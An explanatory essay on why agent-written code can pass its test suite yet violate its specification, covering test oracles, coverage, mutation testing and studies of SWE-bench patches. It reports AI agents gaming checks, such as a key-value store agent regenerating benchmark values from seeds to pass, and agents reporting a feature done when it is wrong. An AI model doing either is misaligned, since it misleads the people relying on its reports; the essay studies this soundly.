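# Code That Passes Its Tests but Not Its Specification: Why Test Suites Miss Wrong Agent Behaviour and How a Failing Test States Intent

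## Intent, specification, tests and code

A coding agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it considers a task done. Programmers usually judge the result, at least at first, by the program's test suite, the automated tests that people or agents have written for it. The suite is "green" when every test passes and "red" when any test fails. A green suite is useful evidence, but code can compile and pass every test and still do something other than what the programmer asked for. Programmers knew about this problem long before AI, but *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) points out that agents produce code faster than people can review it line by line, so programmers rely more on the tests.

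Distinguishing between intent, specification, tests and code helps explain how code can pass its tests and still behave wrongly. Intent is what the person who asks for the code wants it to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. The specification is the written statement of what the code must do, which may be a forty-page document or one line typed to an agent. A test runs the code on one chosen input and compares the actual output with the expected output, using a line called an assertion.

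Different checks cover different parts of this chain. A compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, checks grammar and, in many languages, types. Type checking will reject a program that multiplies a price by a customer's name, but it can't determine what the price should be. A test specifies the expected result, but only for the inputs somebody picked, and no automatic check compares that expected result with what the person wanted. Better tools cannot close this gap, because a tool can only compare one written thing with another. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that intent has no authoritative record, because any statement of it already belongs to the specification.

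Sion and April put the chain into logical notation, borrowing from the requirements researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. Let R be what the stakeholders require, S the specification, W the assumptions about the world in which the program will run, and P the program. Correct development needs two things to hold:

- P ⊨ S: the program satisfies the specification.
- S ∧ W ⊨ R: the specification, together with the assumptions about the world, is enough to deliver what the stakeholders require.

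Tests check the first line on a sample of cases. If the second line is false, a program can satisfy the first line fully and still not do what people wanted.

### How an agent's loop comes to an end

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for its coding agent, describes three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes a similar cycle in OpenAI's agent Codex, which takes input from a user and has the language model produce either a response or a "tool call". A tool call is a request to do something outside the model, such as opening a file or running a command. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and feeds the result back as text, and the model then produces its next step.

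Suppose the task is to add a shipping charge to a web shop. The model asks for the file that computes the bill, reads it, issues an edit, and asks to run the test suite. If the output shows a failure, the model edits the code and runs the suite again. If the output shows that every test passed, the model will most likely write a short message that the feature is ready. In an ordinary exchange, the model decides by default when to stop. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop ends when "Claude judges it has completed the task" or needs more context. The person is then supposed to check the code, which the model has judged to work.

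The test run weighs heavily in that judgment because the agent has little else to go on. The specification is prose, which the agent can't run to get a pass or fail, and the intent is in somebody's head. A test run is quick, takes little compute and gives an unambiguous result, and the agent can repeat it as often as it likes. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* reasonably encourages relying on such checks, advising that the more quantitative they are, the easier it is for the agent to verify its own work.

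Sion and April argue that once passing the visible tests ends the loop, passing works as a reward. Any program that passes is accepted, and far more programs pass than meet the specification, because the tests cover only a small part of the possible inputs. Under enough pressure, an agent may exploit this gap. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the measure stands for. An honest mistake that no test covers also lets the loop end. If the agent wrote the tests too, the code and tests can share the same misreading of the specification, so the wrong code passes.

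### A shipping rule and two green tests

Here is the shop's rule. Goods worth €50 or more after discounts ship free; otherwise shipping costs €5. An agent delivers this function, in the programming language Python, along with two tests:

```python
def total(goods, coupon=0):        # coupon in percent
    shipping = 0 if goods >= 50 else 5
    return goods * (100 - coupon) / 100 + shipping

def test_large_order_ships_free():
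    assert total(100) == 100

def test_small_order_pays_shipping():
    assert total(30) == 35
```

Both tests pass. Without a coupon, goods of €100 give a total of €100 and goods of €30 give a total of €35, as the rule requires. The tests are also reasonable, since one covers free shipping and the other covers paid shipping.

A 20% coupon reduces €60 of goods to €48, which is under the threshold, so the customer owes €5 for shipping and €53 in all. The function returns €48 because its second line compares the threshold with the price before the discount, while the rule uses the price after it. Computing the discounted price first and comparing that with 50 fixes the error.

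With a 20% coupon, the error affects only goods priced from €50 up to, but not including, €62.50, and the shop loses €5 each time. Without a coupon, the wrong function and the right one give the same bill at every price, so a programmer could add a thousand more tests like those above, all with correct expected values, and the suite would still pass. If the agent then reports that all tests pass and that it has implemented the shipping rule, the second claim is false.

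### Passing and being correct

A program is correct if it gives the right output on every input the specification covers, but to pass its tests it only has to give the expected output on the inputs in the test suite. The gap between the two is easy to underestimate, and we can measure it by counting in a toy case.

A function that receives four bits and returns one bit has 2⁴ = 16 possible inputs. It assigns 0 or 1 to each input, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such functions, and exactly one of them meets any given complete specification. Each test fixes the output for one input and so rules out half of the remaining functions. Ten distinct tests cover more than half of the inputs but leave 2⁶ = 64 functions that pass them all, and 63 of those are wrong on at least one input. Fifteen tests still leave two functions, so it takes all 16 to identify the correct one.

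Ten passing tests are better evidence that code is correct than the count of 1 in 64 suggests, because an agent does not draw a function at random. It writes something that resembles the specification, and most of the wrong candidates in the count are gibberish no programmer would write. But the wrong candidates that matter are the ones a programmer would write, such as a threshold on the wrong side of a discount, and the count includes those too.

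In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Edsger Dijkstra (1970) argued that testing can show "the presence of bugs" but never "their absence". His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its lifetime, but its owners want every one to be correct because they cannot know in advance which ones they will need.

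The remark is too strong if taken without qualification. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on its ramifications, notes that Dijkstra himself allowed an exception: when the set of inputs is finite, testing every input proves correctness, as the sixteenth test does in the four-bit case. His claim was about what is feasible when the tester treats the mechanism as a sealed box, and he concluded that one has to look inside and reason about the structure. He also saw that small doubts about each component become a large doubt about a large program. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of about p^N, so a hundred components at 99% each give roughly 37%.

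### The oracle problem

The shipping function is small enough to run on every combination of price from one cent to €1,000 and whole-percent coupon from 0 to 100. There are about ten million combinations, and a computer can run through them in seconds, but checking the results would require ten million right answers. A second program could supply them, but it would have to apply the rule correctly, which is the task the agent was supposed to do.

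A test oracle is the means of judging whether a program's output is right. It may be an expected value, a rule, a reference program or a person. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, credits the computer scientist William Howden with introducing the term in 1978. In a later definition, quoted on the software-testing blog DevelopSense, Howden wrote that testing requires an "external mechanism" for checking output, such as tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or informal descriptions of the design. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) considers programs for which no such mechanism is available. One answer it gives is the pseudo-oracle, a separately written program that takes the same inputs, so that testers can investigate any case where the two outputs differ. Weyuker also remarked that testers can often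 be sure a result is wrong without knowing the right one. For example, a tester can reject a bill total of minus three euros without calculating the correct total.

Barr and colleagues define the oracle problem as the challenge of telling, for a given input, the desired behaviour from behaviour that may be incorrect. They collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the answer comes from:

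| Source of the answer | Publications | What it offers for the shipping bug |
|---|---|---|
| A formal specification | 317 | Catches it, if somebody writes the rule in formal terms |
| Something derived, such as an earlier version of the program | 245 | Helps only if the earlier version handled coupons correctly |
| Implicit signs of failure, such as a crash | 76 | Nothing: the function runs without complaint |
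| No automatic oracle | 56 | A person works out €53 by hand |

Barr and colleagues write that when nothing else is adequate, the final source for the correct output remains the human, who may know about expectations, norms and domain facts that no document mentions. An agent can easily generate many test inputs, but the expected outputs are harder to produce because each one is a claim about what somebody wants.

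Oracles also go wrong in two ways, which *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the miss, where the tester believes that a faulty program has passed, and the false alarm, where the tester believes that a sound program has failed. A tester without a list of correct totals for the shipping rule might rely on the seemingly obvious rule that a bigger coupon should never make an order more expensive. This check would accept the faulty function, which obeys the rule at every price, and reject the correct one. Under the correct function, goods of €50 cost €50 without a coupon, but a 2% coupon reduces them to €49, so the order loses free shipping and costs €54.

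### The requirement gap and the model gap

Under the written rule, the customer with the €54 bill pays €4 more for having used a coupon. The shop's owner may accept this to keep the rule simple, or may never have thought about it. If the owner sees the bill and objects, then even the function that follows the specification is wrong, and comparing the code with the specification could not have revealed the fault.

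Krentsel and colleagues, a UC Berkeley group that includes the computer scientist Ion Stoica, use the term "requirement gap" for this distance between what stakeholders want and what the requirements state. It opens when a specification omits something, is ambiguous or contains conflicting demands, and it can open later when people change their minds. Their second gap, the model gap, is the difference between the conditions developers assume when they check a program and the conditions it meets in use. ("Model" here means a picture of the operating environment, not a language model.) For example, there is a model gap if every test of the shop applies at most one coupon but real customers combine two. According to Metadata's *HPTS 2026 (Day 1)* (2026), Stoica's example in a keynote was the early-warning radar at Thule, which gave a warning of a massive missile attack on 5 October 1960. The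 moon, which nobody had included in the model, had risen and was reflecting the radar's own signal back to it.

The agent's shipping bug falls into a third gap, which Krentsel and colleagues call the evaluation gap: the checks accept a program that violates the written requirements under the assumed conditions. The rule says "after discounts" and a coupon is an ordinary input, yet the code breaks the rule. This gap can be closed in principle by a formal proof that the function follows the rule for every price and coupon. However, no proof can show that the rule is what the owner wanted or that the assumed conditions match the real ones, and the Berkeley group argues that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that either of the other two gaps is closed. More reviewers help little if they all start from the same incomplete documents. The group makes an exception for tightly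 bounded cases. If all anyone wants from an 8-bit adder is the right sum (modulo 256) for each pair of inputs, the specification can state everything they want and the model can contain everything relevant about the world. Both gaps return if someone also cares about power consumption.

Both gaps appeared in work by many of the same researchers. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes Jitskit, a pipeline in which agents write a key-value store from scratch and keep revising it for speed. A key-value store is a simple database that saves each value under a name, the key, which a client later uses to get the value back. In one run, the specification gave the store an 8 GB memory budget. The first workable version used 8.0 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the evaluation starting. Nobody had thought to ask for headroom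 because any experienced engineer would have left some. Once the researchers added a line about headroom, the same agent left about 15% free.

In the better-known incident, throughput jumped roughly sixfold after about twelve rounds without progress. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a pseudo-random number generator in the part that answers read requests. The benchmark, YCSB, computes each value from the key and a small seed by a fixed formula. The agent's new version kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value whenever a client asked for it. The recomputed bytes matched those the benchmark had written, so the correctness checks passed, and the whole workload now fitted in memory. In the paper's example specification, which has 250 million keys and 100-byte values, the full values need 25 GB and the seeds need 4 GB.

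Later accounts simplify the story slightly. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, writes that the agent "had stopped storing data", and Metadata's notes on the keynote describe a store that computes each value directly from the key. In the original report, the store still kept seeds but no longer kept the values that clients supplied. That is still a serious fault, because a customer's address, unlike a benchmark value, cannot be regenerated from a seed.

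Krentsel and colleagues see both gaps here. In their view, the model gap is that the benchmark's values were predictable, unlike real ones, and the requirement gap is that the specification never said a store must keep whatever values clients supply. They say few people would think to write that down, and they hadn't done so themselves. Metadata's author, who works on formal methods, strongly disagrees, arguing that it would be among the very first requirements a specifier wrote, because the purpose of a specification is to state the obvious.

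The example specification gives the objection some support. It requires a read to return the "last Upsert", the last value written, and a store that can only reproduce values made by one formula breaks this requirement as soon as it receives any other value. If the agent worked from a text like that one, the written rule was good enough, and the code passed only because the test values were predictable. The memory budget is then the clearer example of a requirement gap. Liu and colleagues' own remedy is to change the test conditions. They would fill the benchmark with values that contain fresh hidden randomness on every run, and add checks such as restarting the store and reading the values back, which it can only pass if it kept them.

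## How a test catches a fault, and how a suite misses one

Both green tests of the shipping function run its faulty line, and both pass. For a test to fail because of a fault, four things have to happen in order:

1. The test must reach the faulty code. A test of the shop's login page never calls the shipping function, so it cannot expose the bug.
2. The faulty code must disturb the program's state, so that some variable holds a wrong value. With goods of €100 and a 20% coupon, the function compares €100 with the threshold when it should compare €80. Both are above €50, so shipping is free either way.
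3. The disturbance must travel to an output. With goods of €60 and the same coupon, the shipping charge is zero when it should be €5. But suppose the checkout page then waives shipping for members of a loyalty scheme. A member's bill comes out right anyway.
4. An assertion must check the part of the output that is wrong. A test which only asserts that the €60 order now costs less than €60 accepts the wrong bill of €48 and the right one of €53.

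*Error Propagation and Elimination in Computer Programs* (Morell and Hamlet, 1981), a University of Maryland report, contains an early version of this model. It defines a "creation condition", which guarantees that a wrong statement affects the computation, and a "propagation condition", which guarantees that the effect produces a wrong output. Morell and Hamlet wanted a passing test to establish more than that the program works on one input. If a run meets both conditions for a suspected error and the output is still correct, the program cannot contain that error. *PIE* (Voas, 1992) turned the model into three probabilities to estimate statistically: that a piece of code runs, that it affects the data, and that the affected data changes the output.

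According to *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018), Ammann and Offutt later added the fourth condition to cover cases where much of a program's final state is wrong but the oracle checks only a part that is right.

Testers use the term coincidental correctness when a faulty line runs and no failure appears. *An analysis of test data selection criteria using the RELAY model of fault detection* (Richardson and Thompson, 1992) calls it extremely common and "the bane of testing". Measurements of how often errors fail to reach the output range from 7.4% to 78% in the earlier studies listed in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs with Real Faults* (2020), but those studies differ in programming language, in whether the faults were real or planted, and in what they counted.

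### The failure region of the shipping bug

Shimeall, Bolchoz and Griffin (1991), in *Analytical Derivation of Software Failure Regions*, call the set of all inputs on which a given fault produces a failure its failure region. They derive the region from the code by writing the first three conditions as formulas that must all hold. For the shipping function, let g be the price of the goods in euros and c the coupon in percent.

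- Every call runs the faulty line, so the first condition always holds.
- The shipping charge is wrong when the price before the discount and the price after it fall on different sides of the threshold. A discount never raises a price, so this means g ≥ 50 and g × (100 − c)/100 < 50.
- The function adds shipping to the bill it returns, so a wrong charge always reaches the output.

For any coupon below 100%, the failure region is therefore 50 ≤ g < 5000/(100 − c). A 20% coupon gives a range from €50 up to €62.50, and a 50% coupon extends it to €100.

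Suppose a tester draws prices uniformly at random from €0 to €200, always applies the 20% coupon, and knows the right bill each time. The region is €12.50 wide, so one test finds the fault with probability 12.5/200, or 6.25%. Twenty tests all miss it with probability 0.9375²⁰, about 27.5%, and the tester needs 47 tests to bring the chance of a miss below 5%. If only one order in ten had the coupon, twenty tests would miss the fault about 88% of the time.

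If a program fails each test with probability p, then the probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, give the probability of at least one failure as 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The same formula puts an upper bound on a program's likely failure rate after n passing tests. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 gives a p of roughly 3/n. A program with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test, so testers state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. A thousand passes give a bound of 0.3%. Twenty passes give 15% (13.9% if calculated exactly), which is far too high to rule out a fault that shows up in 6.25% of cases.

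The bound assumes that the tests are independent, that their inputs occur as often as in real use, and that the oracle detects every wrong output. A suite of hand-picked tests is not guaranteed to meet any of these assumptions, and it may do much better or much worse than random testing. For example, a price of exactly €50, the threshold, is in the failure region for every coupon above zero, so a tester who tries that price with such a coupon finds the fault immediately, while tests without coupons never find it.

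Testers often divide the inputs into classes, such as small and large orders, and test one or more from each. Hamlet and Taylor used simulations to compare this method with testing the same number of randomly chosen inputs. In one series of simulations, random testing was always at least 80% as effective. They concluded that classes help only when they direct more tests to places where failures are likely. The two passing shipping tests sensibly divide orders into those above and below the threshold, but neither class singles out the orders that the code handles incorrectly.

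### Coverage

Programmers can't know the failure region of a fault they haven't found, so they use measures that a tool can compute from the code and the tests. The most common is coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, describe three kinds. Statement coverage counts the statements that run, and decision coverage (also called branch coverage) counts the branches taken. Modified condition coverage is stricter and requires 2ⁿ tests for a decision that combines n true-or-false conditions. A US aviation standard requires a similar measure for the most critical aircraft software.

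The two passing shipping tests score 100% on all three measures. They run every line and take both branches of the only decision. That decision has a single condition, so two tests are enough even for the strictest measure.

Coverage measures only the first of the four conditions for detection, so a programmer could delete both assertions and coverage would stay at 100%. Morell and Hamlet give the example of a program that should return the larger of two numbers, a and b. It correctly returns a when a is larger, but otherwise it returns −a instead of b. The inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) run every path, and the program correctly returns 1 for both. Given (2, 3), it returns −2 instead of 3. Low coverage is still worth knowing about, since no test can find a fault in code it never runs.

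### Mutation testing

Mutation testing covers all four conditions by planting faults and checking whether the suite detects them. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a different constant, a reversed comparison or a missing function call. It then runs the suite on each mutant. A mutant is "killed" if any test fails and survives if every test passes. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

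Richardson and Thompson trace the idea to Hamlet and, independently, to DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward in the late 1970s. It assumes that programmers write code that is nearly right, and that tests which catch simple faults also catch more complicated ones.

Here are four mutants of the shipping function, with the bills they produce in the two green tests:

| Change to the code | Goods of €100 (expected: 100) | Goods of €30 (expected: 35) | Result |
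|---|---|---|---|
| `5` becomes `6` | 100 | 36 | killed |
| `>=` becomes `<` | 105 | 30 | killed |
| `>=` becomes `>` | 100 | 35 | survives |
| `100 - coupon` becomes `100 + coupon` | 100 | 35 | survives |

A surviving mutant usually points to a missing test, even when the suite has 100% coverage. The third mutant survives because no test uses goods worth exactly €50. The fourth turns every discount into a surcharge and survives because no test uses a coupon.

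Some mutants survive because no test could kill them. Inozemtseva and Holmes describe a loop that counts up one at a time and stops when the counter equals 10. If a tool changes the condition to "at least 10", the loop still stops at the same point. This mutant is equivalent to the original program, so the mutation score should exclude it. No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, so people have to inspect the survivors. In large studies, researchers often assume instead that any mutant the full suite misses is equivalent, which overstates the number of equivalent mutants. Under that assumption, between 0.4% and 35% of the mutants in Inozemtseva and Holmes's five programs were equivalent.

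### How well the scores predict real faults

Inozemtseva and Holmes built 31,000 test suites by drawing tests at random from the existing suites of five large Java programs, and used mutants in place of real faults. Among suites of the same size, they found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and the share of mutants killed. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted that share no better than simple ones.

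Other researchers dispute whether to compare suites of equal size. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) reviews four studies whose results seem to conflict. Two of them compared mutation scores with the detection of real faults. Just and colleagues, using 357 real faults, found a moderate to strong correlation, stronger than the one for coverage. Papadakis and colleagues, using 231 faults from the same collection, found that the correlation became weak or negligible once they fixed the size of the suite. Chen and colleagues consider fixing the size unrealistic. In their own data, suites built to reach a given mutation score detected more real faults than suites built to reach the same level of coverage, but the mutation-based suites were also substantially larger.

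Many real faults don't resemble any mutant. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults. A mutant is "coupled" to a fault if, roughly, the tests that detect one also detect the other. About half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant. A high mutation score gives much less assurance that a suite will catch the rest.

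When language models write the tests, coverage is often too high to distinguish good suites from bad ones. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) examined suites whose coverage was close to 100% but whose mutation scores varied, and found a correlation of only 0.11 between the two. Suites with more assertions tended to have slightly lower mutation scores.

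In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 language models write about 101,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models worked from the corrected code, a model's average branch coverage and average mutation score each correlated at about 0.86 with the share of bugs its tests could detect, so both scores were good for ranking the models. Among suites from a single model, the scores correlated only weakly with bug detection.

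When the models worked from the buggy code, coverage was a poor predictor in every comparison. Zhao and colleagues could not use mutation scores there, because mutation testing requires every test to pass on the original program. A test that exposes the bug fails on that program, so the tester would have to remove it before starting. A programmer checking an agent's new code has much the same problem, since the code may already be wrong.

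### Requirements that mutation testing cannot see

A programmer who acted on the surviving mutants of the shipping function might add these three tests:

```python
assert total(50) == 50
assert total(49) == 54
assert total(100, 20) == 80
```

All three expected values follow the shop's rule. The tests kill all four mutants in the table, and any other mutant that raises or lowers a whole number by one, changes the comparison, or swaps plus with minus or times with divide. The faulty function still passes all three tests. Mutation testing compares each mutant with the existing code, so it measures how well the tests detect changes to the code's current behaviour. If the agent misunderstood the rule, the tests can detect changes to behaviour that was already wrong.

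A requirement that nobody implemented is even harder to catch this way. Suppose the owner also asked for a €20 surcharge on furniture and the agent forgot it. No line of code deals with furniture, so the tool has nothing to change, and a suite with no furniture orders can still get a perfect score. Richardson and Thompson note that testing aimed at particular faults in the code can detect an omission only by chance, and that a method would generally have to consider the requirements to do better. Hamlet and Taylor write that tests based on the specification are particularly good at finding "missing logic", which they call the most common programming mistake.

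Mutants can also come from requirements. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) used coding agents to break one specified requirement at a time in a working program. If a suite has no test for that requirement, the mutant survives. This exposes gaps that ordinary mutants miss, but it requires a written requirement and a program that already meets it, and a team building something new has no such program.

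### What ordinary suites leave unchecked

Some requirements go unchecked because no test creates the situation in which the program breaks them. The most obvious cases involve combinations of features. The shipping bug, for example, appears only with both a coupon and a price near the threshold. In an example from Egashira and colleagues, a `run` command had to accept several file paths, and the mutant ignored the second. One agent's test supplied two paths and killed the mutant, while another agent's test supplied only one and missed it. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since a program with twenty on/off options has more than a million possible settings.

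Security requirements involve inputs that an honest user would never send. The shipping function accepts any number as a coupon, so if a customer alters the web request to claim a 150% discount on goods of €100, the function returns a bill of −€50. Other faults appear only when many requests arrive together. Suppose a coupon is valid for the first 100 orders. The code may count correctly when a test places one order at a time, yet accept the coupon on 103 orders during a sale because several requests read the counter before any of them updated it.

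Other requirements go unchecked because the assertions check the wrong thing. A test may miss side effects, which are changes a program makes besides returning an answer. A checkout may have to mark a single-use coupon as spent, for instance. If the code fails to do this and the test checks only the bill, the suite passes and the customer can use the coupon again. Tests of a program's output can also miss requirements about how the code is structured. If the owner asks for one shipping function shared by the website and the invoicing program, but the agent pastes a copy into each, both produce the same bills until somebody edits only one copy.

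Requirements about what must not happen are even harder to check. Morell and Hamlet's example is a file system whose COPY command must not destroy the original file. A test that opens only the new copy will not detect that the original is gone. An assertion that the original is intact fixes that case. But if COPY must change nothing else, the requirement applies to every other file on the disk, and the tester has to decide which of them to check.

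## What closer checking finds in code that passed its tests

Around 2015, researchers in automated program repair began to count how often code that passes its tests is wrong. A repair tool starts with a program that fails at least one test, tries changes to the code, called patches, and stops when every test passes. Researchers in this field call a patch that passes the available tests "plausible", whether or not it is correct.

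Early studies gave researchers good reason to distinguish plausible patches, which pass the tests, from correct ones. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) summarises the results. Martinez and colleagues inspected 84 plausible patches for real Java bugs by hand and found only 11 correct. Qi and colleagues found that most of the plausible patches they studied amounted to deleting the functionality in question. Smith and colleagues found that held-out tests, which the repair tool cannot access, help to expose wrong patches.

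Deleting functionality can be a surprisingly effective way to make tests pass. Suppose the shop's suite contained only the test for a small order and a failing test that expects €53 for €60 of goods with a 20% coupon. A repair tool could make both tests pass by removing free shipping.

Those early tools did not read a description of the problem, so their error rates are weak evidence about today's agents. An agent starts from a written request, and in the best-known benchmark it never sees the tests used to grade its work.

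### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench is a collection of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or request) that the project's developers have already resolved in a pull request, a bundle of changes that usually contains both a patch and new or altered tests. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The grader then applies the agent's patch, adds the developers' test changes, and runs the test files that the pull request added or changed.

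The agent's patch counts as correct if all those test files pass. They include at least one fail-to-pass test, which fails on the old code and passes with the developers' fix, and, where available, pass-to-pass tests, which check that existing features still work. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks. To create it, OpenAI hired 93 developers to help remove tasks with overly specific or unrelated tests.

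The SWE-bench Verified grader skips every test file that the pull request did not touch. Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests in each project on three agents' 877 passing patches. They found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) broke something the project already had a test for, failing a test that the human patch passed.

### Tests that tell two patches apart

To find faults that no existing test covers, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which compares an agent's patch with the human one:

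1. It runs the project's tests and records which functions they call on the way to the patched code. From these it picks up to ten functions that tests call directly and that lie closest to the change.
2. For each function, it gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code. The model has to work out how the patches differ, then write a test that passes under one and fails under the other.
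3. It runs each new test 20 times under both patches and discards any whose results are unreliable. It also discards tests that reach the patched code by some other route.

PatchDiff found at least one such test for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%.

| Agent | Patches that passed SWE-bench's tests | Failed when all developer tests ran | Behaved differently from the human patch |
|---|---|---|---|
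| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 91 |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 | 97 |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 72 |

A difference in behaviour is not necessarily an error, because an issue may have several acceptable solutions. Wang and colleagues therefore inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 certainly correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches concerned SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With a setting called "evaluate" switched off, creating a point with ordinary whole-number coordinates produced an error saying that imaginary coordinates were not permitted. The human patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, which removed the error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates, a case that no existing test covered.

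In one of the undecided cases, the issue asked for a fix to an error that appeared when users saved a figure from the plotting library Matplotlib. The agent's patch left the reloaded figure without its canvas, the object it is drawn on, while the human patch kept the canvas accessible. The issue did not specify which behaviour users needed, so neither the agent nor the researchers could tell whether the agent's patch was right.

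If the sample is typical, about 11% of all the plausible patches were wrong, and the agents' reported success rates were a little over six percentage points too high. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the share would be about 31%. The true share could be higher still, because PatchDiff can miss differences, and it relied on GPT-4o mini, a small model even at the time. One researcher made most of the judgements and consulted a second on unclear cases.

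The inspection also suggests that extra changes are a useful place for reviewers to look. Among the 77 patches, 21 differed because the agent had changed something extra, and only 4 because it had left something out. Eight of the 22 wrong patches were wrong because of a faulty extra change.

### What maintainers would accept

A project's maintainers know things about it that its issues and tests leave out. In a study published in March 2026, researchers asked four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 agent-written patches for 95 issues. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged into the main code. The researchers did not tell them who had written each patch.

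The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had merged, so a rejection is weak evidence that a patch is wrong. The researchers allowed for this by dividing the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On average over five models, the adjusted rate was still about 24 percentage points below the SWE-bench score (the raw difference was about 35 points). By this measure, maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent patches that passed the tests.

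Many of the rejected patches work. For each rejection, the maintainers recorded whether the patch failed to do what the issue asked, broke other code, or was of poor quality, such as being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. Only the first two are faults in what the program does. The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also flagged more of its passing patches for failing to do what the issue asked. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality.

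So the 24 points should not be read as a rate of wrong behaviour. The maintainers may also have missed some faults, because they reviewed old versions of the code without the usual automated checks. The agents had a single attempt, without the chance to respond to comments that a human contributor would normally have. All five models date from 2024 and 2025.

Cognition, which sells a coding agent, published newer results in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of larger tasks with grading criteria written by open-source maintainers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Each score is a weighted total of the criteria, with zero for any solution that fails an essential one, so it is not the share of patches a maintainer would merge. The results suggest that the problem persists in newer models.

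### Accepted contest submissions

A programming contest leaves little doubt about what the code should do. The problem statement specifies the required output and the permitted inputs, and experts write a hidden test suite. If faulty programs pass those tests, a vague request cannot be much of the reason.

*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,375 submissions that had passed the official tests for 106 problems on the contest site AtCoder. Human contestants wrote these programs, so the audit measures the quality of the tests, not of AI-written code. Five coding agents each wrote new tests designed to be difficult. Each agent saw only the problem statement and one human solution, not the official tests or the submissions being audited.

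A new test that fails an accepted program might be wrong, so the researchers needed a way to judge correctness that did not depend on the official tests. They took the expected output from eight accepted solutions. A separate program, written from the problem statement alone, checked that each input was permitted. For example, if the statement promises that a network of tasks contains no cycles, a program that mishandles a cycle is not wrong.

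These precautions reduced the count considerably. The tests written by one agent, OpenAI's Codex, produced 729 repeatable failures. The researchers then compared the disputed outputs with those of 80 accepted submissions for each problem. In 125 cases, most submissions agreed with the program that had failed, so the researchers stopped counting it as a failure. All but two of these cases came from a single problem, where the eight reference solutions disagreed with the majority. Another 15 failures were only rounding differences.

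That left 589 confirmed faults, or 2.9% of the accepted submissions, spread over 74 of the 106 problems. Most of the faulty programs gave a wrong answer, and 44 crashed. Adding the faults that the other four agents found brought the total to 906, or 4.4%, and both figures are minimums.

The official suites were not particularly weak. When Xie and colleagues reran them on submissions that AtCoder had rejected, the official suites caught 93.6% of the logic errors, while the agents' suites each caught between 91.9% and 93.2%. Suites of almost equal strength can evidently miss different programs. The 2.9% figure does not carry over to ordinary software, which is larger and rarely has such a complete specification, but there is little reason to expect ordinary test suites to do better.

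### Requirements that never reached the agent

Most requests to an agent are much less detailed than a contest problem. In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) tested whether models would meet requirements that had been removed from a problem's description. They deleted one or more requirements from the descriptions of each of 49 small Python problems and wrote hidden tests for the deleted requirements. A visible test covered the rest. For example, one problem originally required the unique values in a list in ascending order. The shortened description left out the order, and a hidden test checked it.

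Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, wrote five solutions to each problem. For every problem, Haing and colleagues calculated an intent violation rate:

**intent violation rate = solutions that pass the visible test but fail a hidden one ÷ solutions that pass the visible test**

Sonnet 4.6 passed the visible tests 94.3% of the time and had an average violation rate of 54.5%. GPT-4.1 passed them 92.7% of the time and had an average violation rate of 63.5%. The difference between the models may be due to chance, because the uncertainty is large with so few problems (the 95% interval for Sonnet 4.6's violation rate runs from 40% to 68%).

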